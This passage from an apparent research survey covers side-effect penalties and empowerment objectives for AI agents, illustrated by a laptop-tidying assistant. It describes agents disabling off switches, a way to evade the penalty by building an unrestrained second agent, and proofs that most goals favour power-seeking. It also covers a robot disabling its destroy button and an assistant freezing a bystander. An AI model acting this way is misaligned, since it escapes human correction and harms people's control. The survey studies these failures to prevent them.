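Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost abilities instead of lost states. The designer supplies auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the total future reward that the agent could earn under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

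R(s,a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅)

where R is the reward for the task. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose the assistant has three auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it could score 6, 3 and 1 on them, a total of 10. If it deletes the footage, it could score 1, 3 and 2. The scores change by 5, 0 and 1, so the penalty is λ × 6/10, or 0.6λ. Archiving the footage changes only the first score, from 6 to 5.8, so the penalty is 0.02λ. At the team's default of λ = 0.67, the penalties are 0.40 for deleting and 0.01 for archiving. If the task reward is 1 for deleting and 0.7 for archiving, the rewards minus penalties are 0.60 and 0.69, so the assistant archives.

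Deletion made the third goal easier to achieve, yet this gain added to the penalty. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent about to be switched off could do better on almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include the user's. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one. They tested this with goals that gave each state a random number between 0 and 1, normally using thirty at a time. In five gridworlds, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. AUP avoided all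 five, while an agent without a penalty did the first three.

A version of relative reachability disabled the switch and put the vase back. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to the fact that it ignores gains. They expect that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as AUP does.

In a simpler version of AUP, five random goals were enough to prevent most of these side effects. If abilities were unrelated, it would probably take an enormous number of random goals to get one that protected the crate. This is the best evidence for Christiano's suggestion that some means serve many ends, because the designers drew the ends at random and the agent still protected the means.

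### Rewarding possible future tasks

Two years after the relative reachability paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They add a reward for being able to do it:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

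F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to that task's goal. D(s) is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before then. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

On its own, this reward makes an agent meddle. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Suppose there are four equally likely future tasks, each two steps away, and two of them need the sushi. With γ = 0.9, a task two steps away is worth 0.81. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, all four tasks remain possible and their average value is 0.81. If the customer eats the sushi, only two remain possible and the average falls to about 0.41, so the agent has a reason to take the dish.

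To prevent this, the team imagines a second agent that has followed the baseline of doing nothing. A future task counts only once both agents can complete it, so its value becomes E[γ^max(N, N′)], where N′ is the second agent's number of steps. In the second agent's world the customer has eaten the sushi, so the two tasks that need it are worth nothing, whatever the first agent does. The average is about 0.41 whether or not the first agent interferes, so it leaves the dish alone.

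The table gives the average number of times per episode that trained agents interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. In the last column, the agent had to collect two coins without trapping two boxes against the walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
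| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The network coped, but still trapped about one of the three.

Krakovna and colleagues also proved that when each action has only one possible outcome, the version with a baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Because F is a probability distribution over ends, this implies that relative reachability, like counting options, treats all ends as equally likely. The team suggests learning F from human feedback instead.

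### What doing nothing stands for

Each of these methods compares an action with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the agent's behavior as much as the penalty does.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. But the world changes by itself, and an agent that compares the world with its starting state will try to prevent those changes. In the 2018 experiments, agents that combined this baseline with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt. An assistant with the same baseline might restore files that its user had just deleted.

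A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes the agent's incentive to interfere but gives it an incentive to undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

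A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. It can miss delayed effects, because a vase the agent has dropped from a tall building will break whether or not the agent does anything more. Designers therefore simulate doing nothing for some time after each action and compare the results. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show that this can still fail. In their example, an agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent pays a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline already includes the broken vase. Closing the door would take an extra step and bring the agent no benefit, so it leaves the door open.

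For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends going back to a baseline in which the agent never acted. That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but the same kind of baseline had led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent brings the world closer to what would have happened without it. Closing the door is right and returning the vase is wrong because people want the vase whole, and neither baseline reflects that preference.

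"Doing nothing" can also be a bad standard. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee inside would spill anyway, so a stepwise baseline imposes no penalty for spilling it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but according to the paper, this is hard to define without reference to the task.

The tidying case has a similar gap. If the user's web address will lapse tonight unless somebody answers the renewal notice, the loss would also happen under inaction, so the assistant isn't penalized for letting it happen. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, since they want to penalize only what the agent causes. But the user loses the option whatever the cause, and the formula for option value includes that loss. These penalties therefore make an agent less likely to destroy options, but they give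 it no reason to save options that are about to disappear.

### One auxiliary goal in a larger world

Gridworlds have dozens of states, few enough for a computer to work through one by one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for making grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The game also contained fragile patterns of green cells that did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

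The team used a single auxiliary goal and did not choose it by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network called an autoencoder then learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation. The agent spent the remaining 3.9 million steps learning the real task as the team gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1. One task needed another million steps, and the task with random sources of new cells had a slightly different schedule.

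The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The averages cover several sets of eight randomly generated levels.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| The same, with more green cells around | Lower | 63% |
| The same, with random sources of yellow cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

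A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state protected green cells better in two of the tasks. But the agent earned less reward with this penalty in all four tasks, and where random sources kept creating yellow cells, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal was enough because destroying a pattern leaves an agent less able to achieve almost any goal one might pick. But their goal came from an autoencoder that had learned which features of the view varied most, and the agent usually did worse when the team replaced the autoencoder with a random combination of pixels. Using four or eight goals did not bring the improvement the team had seen in the gridworlds. The team tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, but in a separate experiment where every episode had a new level, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalized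 agent.

The green patterns were easy to protect in one respect, because the agent could see damage to them. Deleting a two-kilobyte key barely changes the disk, so an auxiliary goal based on how the disk looks would protect 200 gigabytes of junk far better than the key. These methods become much more useful if the assistant's world model includes what the key opens, which requires representing the backup's contents as something that can be open or locked. Deleting the key then makes every state with an open backup unreachable and reduces the attainable value of every goal that needs the backup's contents.

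### Learning which actions cannot be undone

The methods so far either use a model of the world or learn separate values for each goal. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate reversibility from experience alone, which needs less computation. They take two observations from a recording of an agent's behaviour, shuffle them, and train a neural network to predict which came first. The network does no better than chance when the agent walks back and forth between two rooms, but it will always be right when one observation shows an egg and the other an omelette. When the network assigns a very high probability to one order, the method treats the step from the earlier observation to the later one as irreversible.

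The team proved that this is a usable proxy. If an agent following a fixed policy has probability p of returning to a state after some action, the network's ideal estimate of the probability that the original state comes after the new one is at least p/2. A very low estimate therefore shows that this agent will rarely return. If the agent also takes every action with at least some minimum probability, a low enough estimate rules out a return within a given number of steps under any policy.

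An agent can use the estimate to subtract a penalty for steps that look irreversible, or to reject such actions and choose again. An agent given the penalty and no other reward learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for the maximum of 200 steps, because a falling pole is hard to bring back. In another test, where grass turned brown when stepped on, an agent that rejected irreversible actions learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass throughout training, though it learned more slowly. Adding the penalty also improved an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box against a wall often makes a level impossible to solve. The agent learned to solve all 1,000 levels in the set.

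This is the clearest case of a system learning part of option preservation without information about ends. Like an imitator, it needs recordings of behaviour, but everyday recordings are unsuitable. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one place before another, the network will learn that this is the only possible order. Their method therefore assumes agents that are still changing and that act partly at random. If people tidying their laptops habitually check their email before sorting their photos, the network may wrongly learn that nobody can check email afterwards.

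*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out two further weaknesses. The network can miss a long route back because it compares only observations close together in time, and a single threshold for all actions needs retuning in each environment. The paper replaces the network with a running count of how often the agent returns to a state within a chosen number of steps, and adds a mechanism that takes the agent back after a bad move.

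Even a perfect estimate would show only which actions people can't take back. It would not show which of those they would regret.

### The vase and the log

A small example shows why that matters. An agent can stand in one of two positions, a vase is intact or broken, and a log is blank or written, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The agent can move freely, but it can't mend the vase or erase the log.

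At first the agent can reach all eight states. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which the vase is intact. If it writes in the log, it can no longer reach the four in which the log is blank. With γ = 1, so that distance doesn't matter, relative reachability gives both actions a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. The two actions also score the same under the future-task reward with every state equally likely, and under a perfect estimate of reversibility.

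Random auxiliary goals don't help on average. Suppose each goal gives every state a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can settle in the best state it can reach. The best of eight numbers averages 8/9 and the best of four averages 4/5, so either action lowers the average by about 0.09. This average is Arrow's measure of an option set when all preferences are equally likely, and it depends only on the number of options.

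Changing β doesn't help either. Suppose walking through the vase saves time worth 3, while writing in the log brings a reward of 2. To protect the vase, 0.5β has to be more than 3. But then the penalty for writing in the log is larger than the reward, so the agent never keeps a record.

Information about what people may want separates the two actions. Suppose the designer thinks that a future user will want the vase intact with probability 0.9 and the log blank with probability 0.1, and weights each state by the chance that it is the one wanted. The penalty is then 0.9β for breaking the vase and 0.1β for writing in the log, so any β between about 3.4 and 20 protects the vase and allows the log. The designer could also leave the log out of the description of the world, which leaves four states and no penalty for writing. Either way, somebody who knows what vases and logs are for has told the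 agent which losses matter. The designer needs that knowledge because some blank pages do need protecting, such as a ballot paper that a voter has yet to mark.

Equal weighting of states also makes each broken vase add less to the penalty than the one before. If there are a hundred vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach and adds 0.5. Breaking the second removes half of the rest and adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001. The total penalty for breaking all hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one, although Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability to make the number of broken vases matter. A designer can avoid this by counting vases instead of states, but must first decide that vases are the things to count.

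The information could come from human feedback instead of a list of probabilities, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights this way. In 2019, Rohin Shah and others proposed inferring preferences from the starting state. If a busy room contains intact vases, people have presumably been walking round them. That would help with the vase, since vases don't survive in a busy room by accident. It helps less on a laptop, where footage somebody cares about sits alongside installers nobody has bothered to delete.

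### How much about ends a penalty needs

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that any measure of low impact must take human preferences into account. In his example, a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The bucket water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo the action by refilling the bucket. If somebody has balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing the action takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, the robot cannot undo the action at all.

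Alexander Turner, first author on the AUP papers, replied that an AUP agent would walk around the bucket, because kicking it would disturb most auxiliary goals. He added that AUP is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, and that literal reversibility hardly matters for that purpose. Armstrong answered that a robot sometimes has to kick the bucket. Almost every action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, so an agent that avoids all such actions can do almost nothing.

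Victoria Krakovna restated the objection as the claim that a measure that ignores values can't tell a bucket that matters from an identical one that doesn't, and Armstrong accepted her restatement. She suggested that the designer could set a low β when the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire at the far end of the pool, and could weight states or auxiliary goals to reflect what the bucket is worth. She thought a penalty could use some information about a person's values, as long as it needed less than learning those values in full would. Armstrong said that they then fully agreed.

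A commenter, Michael Cohen, made the best case for doing without preferences. If the salt mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it sets back every goal that uses it by roughly the cost of replacing it, and a mixture with more uses affects more goals. So AUP might protect the industrial bucket more than the ordinary one without any information about people. This argument seems right for things with many uses, less so for the film footage, and it doesn't help with the bathwater, which matters to one person for a reason that hardly any random goal would include.

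Armstrong's *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* describes an AI that can turn on one of several coloured lights or start a nuclear war. Under a utility function that gives an enormous negative value to a yellow light, starting the war is the low-impact choice. Logically, then, somebody has to decide which utility functions count. A commenter replied that an AI that describes the world in natural terms would probably never consider such a function, and that people often solve problems in practice that have no general solution.

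The two views are closer than they look, because natural terms already contain much information about what people care about. Armstrong also grants that this decision is easier than defining a good utility function, since people who disagree about morality still agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about air currents. Shah and Dai settled on this rough idea of ends.

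### Tasks that need irreversible steps, and agents that evade the penalty

A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out tasks that require them, such as making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. These designs therefore use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Whether the agent completes its task then depends on the penalty's strength, λ. In Turner's gridworlds, finishing the task ended the episode and with it the agent's chances of pursuing any auxiliary goal, so the agent received 1 − λ for success and never finished when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving altogether once the final λ was well above 0.5.

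Choosing the penalty's strength can require knowing the designer's ends. Krakovna and colleagues in 2018 tried eight values of the strength β in each gridworld and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer who can check that measure already knows what the side effects are. The 2020 method requires less knowledge because it uses the largest β that still lets the agent complete its task. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a severe penalty and relaxing it until the agent becomes useful. Both procedures require someone to judge only how well the agent does its task. But as the log shows, an agent can complete its task under a penalty strong enough to stop it from doing other harmless and useful things.

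A capable agent might also evade the penalty by building a second agent that pursues the task without restraint and holds the first one back so that its abilities stay the same whatever it does. A stepwise penalty compares what the first agent could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing. These would now always be equal, so the penalty would be zero from then on. One reply is that building the second agent would itself incur a large penalty, since a simulation of what follows would include everything the second agent goes on to do. That reply works only if those effects change what the penalty measures, and AUP measures what the first agent could do, not what its user could do.

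One proposed fix drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to pursue its own task. This closes some loopholes, but not the one with the second agent. It also no longer protects the footage, because deleting someone's film doesn't make an assistant better at tidying.

### Work since 2025

Recent research has mostly built these ideas into larger systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents and adjusts the strength of the penalty to how often the agent causes harm. The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests agents that learn without anyone resetting their environment, and varies how reversible that environment is.

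*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP one part of a design for agents that accept correction. The agent has five separate rewards for, in order of priority, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. Nayebi weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on the others.

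The low-impact part extends AUP to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. Let b be the agent's beliefs about the state before it acts and b′ its beliefs about the state afterwards. Each of k auxiliary utilities uᵢ gives a state a number between 0 and 1. The penalty for a single step is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that a two-kilobyte file is a spare copy of the backup key rather than the only copy. One of its four auxiliary utilities is 1 if the user can open the backup and 0 otherwise. Deleting the file lowers the expected value of that utility from 1 to 0.9. If the other three don't change, the penalty is 0.1/4 = 0.025. Because low impact ranks above the task, the assistant won't accept even this small penalty to free two kilobytes.

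Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, an agent with these rewards always waits for the human's approval when it can, leaves the off switch working, says only true things, and brings the low-impact penalty to zero before it considers the task. For longer interactions, a second theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent violates a safety property, provided it has learned each of the five rewards with a small error and plans nearly optimally.

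The proofs don't depend on which auxiliary utilities the designer chooses, so they can't show that the choice is good. If none of the utilities concerns the backup, deleting its only key incurs no penalty, and the theorem still holds. Nayebi's suggested examples are the off switch and the power supply, which nearly every overseer would want to keep. For a particular person's laptop, somebody has to list what to preserve, or the system has to learn it. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of having data that cover enough cases and a model that generalizes from them.

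## Keeping another person's options open

Suppose the tidying assistant changes the password on the user's laptop without telling them. The user can no longer open any of their files, but relative reachability counts no loss because the assistant can still open, move or archive them all. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that penalties of this kind measure the options an action takes away from the agent, not from people. AUP has the same gap. It would penalize the password change only if the user had been getting in the assistant's way, since locking them out would then make the assistant better able to pursue its auxiliary goals.

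### Why most goals favour keeping options

An agent that protects only its own options can be dangerous, because having options helps with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that most reward functions give an agent reason to seek power, in the sense of keeping many options open.

To see why, suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle in one of three other states, and each of the four outcomes has its own reward. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping its reward with that of any one of the other three states gives a new reward function under which the agent should keep running. The three possible swaps give three different reward functions, so for every reward function that favours shutdown, there are three that favour staying on. With 99 other states, the ratio is 99 to 1.

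Training, however, doesn't draw an agent's goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Rewards for states the agent never visited don't affect that behaviour, so one can swap them freely. If the agent later faces an unfamiliar situation where it must choose between shutting down and continuing, the argument about swaps applies again, and most of the goals that fit its training favour continuing. The proof assumes that the new situation leads to no familiar states, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because training may well favour some of these goals over others. Counting options relies on the same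 assumption, since it treats all ends as equally likely.

The same fact explains why random auxiliary goals work in AUP, and why AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If the assistant copies the user's banking passwords, it can better pursue most of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty rises. Overman and Bayati note that measuring change in both directions helps remove incentives to preserve particular capabilities. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the penalty and the theory of power-seeking together. But limiting the assistant's power doesn't protect the user's. To protect the user's power, a designer needs a measure of what the user can do.

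### Measuring a person's influence

The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state that follows:

empowerment = max I(A; S), with I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action, or sequence of actions, and S is the resulting state. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Their difference, I, is the mutual information between actions and states. The maximum is over all probability distributions the person could use to choose among the available actions.

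Suppose the user's screen has some buttons that open folders.

| What the buttons do | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| Four buttons open four different folders | 2 |
| Four buttons, two of which open the same folder | 1.58 |
| Two buttons, each of which opens the other's folder one time in ten | 0.53 |
| Two buttons, each of which opens a folder at random | 0 |
| Four buttons that no longer respond | 0 |

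The last row describes the laptop with the changed password. The assistant can still reach every folder, but the user's actions no longer affect which one opens.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. It is therefore a way of counting options, and it shares some of the faults of other such counts. A second button that opens the same folder adds nothing to it, but forty exports of one film in different sizes count as forty states.

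*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this fault can be arbitrarily large. In the laptop example, suppose the assistant can install either of two control panels. One opens any of four folders, the only things the user could want, and is worth 2 bits of empowerment. The other only changes the colour of the desktop, but it offers 1,024 shades and is worth 10 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment installs the colour panel.

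The same paper examines a possible remedy: measuring how much an observer could learn from events about which goal the person was pursuing. The shades of the desktop don't affect this measure if no goal involves them. But suppose somebody rewires the folder buttons so that each one reliably opens a wrong folder, and the user keeps pressing them as before. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out which folder the user wanted, so the score stays the same even though the user never gets the right one. Detecting this fault requires measuring whether people attain their goals, which requires a list of goals.

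### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants can try to infer it, or it can increase the person's empowerment and let them pursue it themselves. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly infers that the person wants door B opens only B. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person wouldn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

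In their main simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person on a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The goal-inference assistant started with a set of candidate goals and updated their probabilities as the person moved. The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

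| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

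Computing empowerment is slow, so Du and colleagues also tried a substitute that simulates random actions and measures how widely the final states vary. They used it in a study where people steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site while an assistant could override their controls. The assistant had no information about the site, but it learned to keep the craft stable, and people landed successfully more often.

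The substitute works less well in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a method that neural networks can learn from experience. One network predicts future states from the present situation and the actions of both the person and the assistant. Another makes the same prediction without the person's action. Training is contrastive, meaning the networks learn to match each moment with the future that followed it and not with the futures of other moments. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions, which measures how much the person's action affected what happened.

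On the grid with two blocks, the two methods eventually did about equally well. With five or more, the new method earned much more reward, while the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also reported scores for three kitchen layouts in the cooking game Overcooked, where the assistant worked with a policy cloned from human play.

| Layout | New method | Reward inference | Older method | Random assistant |
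|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, a pot was nearly full, but the assistant waited until its partner put an onion in a different, empty pot and then followed that choice by adding another onion there. None of these partners was a real person, and real people may be less predictable than a cloned policy.

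### The ends inside the theorem

Myers and colleagues also asked when empowering people helps them get what they want. Their measure, effective empowerment, adds up the mutual information over time, with later steps discounted. Call this total 𝓔, and let J be the reward that a person obtains on average across the reward functions they might have. The theorem states that when the discount rate γ is close enough to 1,

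√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) J

where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones and e is the constant 2.718. Effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. If β stays the same, making 𝓔 four times as large doubles that minimum.

The theorem assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their possible reward functions follow a particular distribution. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, each reward function divides a fixed amount of reward among the states, and every division is equally likely. This is a distribution over ends, and like counting options, it favours no outcome over any other. The guarantee is for the average over this distribution, so it doesn't imply that a particular user, with ordinary human wants, will be better off.

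An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment still learns something about the user's ends from their habits, though it never represents those ends as goals. The original definition of empowerment covers everything a person could do, whereas effective empowerment covers what they do at present. If the user never changes the desktop colour, a panel with 1,024 shades adds nothing to their effective empowerment.

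This also weakens the protection of options that people keep but rarely use. Suppose the user opens the photo folder and the work folder equally often, and the film folder once in a thousand times. Deleting the film folder reduces empowerment in the original sense from 1.58 bits to 1, but reduces effective empowerment only from about 1.01 bits to 1. The film footage, the spare key and the old phone number are options of this kind, so a measure based on current behaviour would barely change if they were lost.

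### Assistants that stop at the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while someone types. The method assumes that a programmer has little influence when writing code that anyone could have predicted, and more when making a real decision, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop. To produce training examples, the team cut each existing program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the rest was. They kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold they chose, and trained the assistant to write only that much.

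In a double-blind study, 18 programmers used this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or about 15 words. Seventy-eight per cent said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. The tasks were short programming puzzles, and the programs used for training came from another language model, so the study shows more about when an assistant should end a suggestion than about people's long-term options.

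The method would need changes before an assistant could use it to tidy a disk. In the earlier example, nine people in ten delete their old film footage. Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 in their simulations, which counts any choice with a probability above about 80 per cent as predictable, so the assistant would mostly learn to delete. Acting on predictable choices does little harm in a code editor, because the programmer can reject a wrong suggestion. Option value depends on both how predictable a choice is and how much harm a mistake would do, and the harm can't be inferred from the predictability.

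### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals they could reach. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the discounted probability that the person would attain it if they tried. Their power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals, and ζ, usually 2, favours reliable options over uncertain ones. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

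Because the measure includes a model of human mistakes, maximizing it leads to more sensible behaviour than maximizing empowerment does. An assistant that maximizes empowerment offers as many options as possible, while one that maximizes this measure stops adding them when a longer menu would make people choose badly. It may also ask for confirmation. In one example, a person presses the wrong button one time in ten and the discount rate is 0.99. The assistant does best to wait for an order and one confirmation, because the delay from a second confirmation would outweigh the benefit of fewer mistakes.

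An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It treated every open square as equally likely to be the person's goal and never tried to guess which one was.

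Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome, because an objective designed to protect people's power can also give the robot a reason to protect its own. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people who permanently lose a helpful robot also lose the goals it could have helped them reach. The robot may also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

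Heitzig and Potham want the robot to work without beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but somebody still has to list the possible ones. If the list includes every shade of the desktop, the colour panel looks attractive again. They suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. They also describe a compromise in which the robot weights the goals by their probability and updates the weights as it learns about the person. These weights bring the measure much closer to the formula for option value.

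### When one person's options are another's obstacle

So far the assistant has had only one person to consider. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. The user, assistant and bystander moved around a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The team trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of results covers 100 random layouts.

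| What the assistant can do | Harmed the bystander: maximizing user's empowerment | Harmed the bystander: inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment as harm, so rates near one half are weak evidence of a systematic effect, while the 96 per cent rate is much stronger evidence. The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander repeatedly, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The other kind of assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. But it could harm the bystander in other ways, such as by stopping on the square they were trying to reach. In one layout the bystander began trapped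 in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed that corner.

The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 per cent of them and the rest showed no significant effect, but the user received significantly less reward. Weighting the two people equally was also arbitrary. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives extra protection to whoever has least. In its standard form, if one person loses their last choice between two options, no gain to another person with at least as much power can make up for it.

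These conflicts also arise between people who never meet. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the right to be forgotten. Erasing a record gives one person more control over their life, but other people lose the ability to find or publish it. A measure of total options can't settle such a case without a judgement about whose options matter more.

An assistant won't learn to make that judgement from its own task. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, the learner develops in exactly the same way whatever harms that person. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people into the objective directly. Their agent has a list of value functions that others might have, with a probability for each. When it finishes its task in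 state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γ α Σ P(V) V(s′)

where V is one of the possible value functions, P(V) is its probability and α, the "caring coefficient", sets how much other people count.

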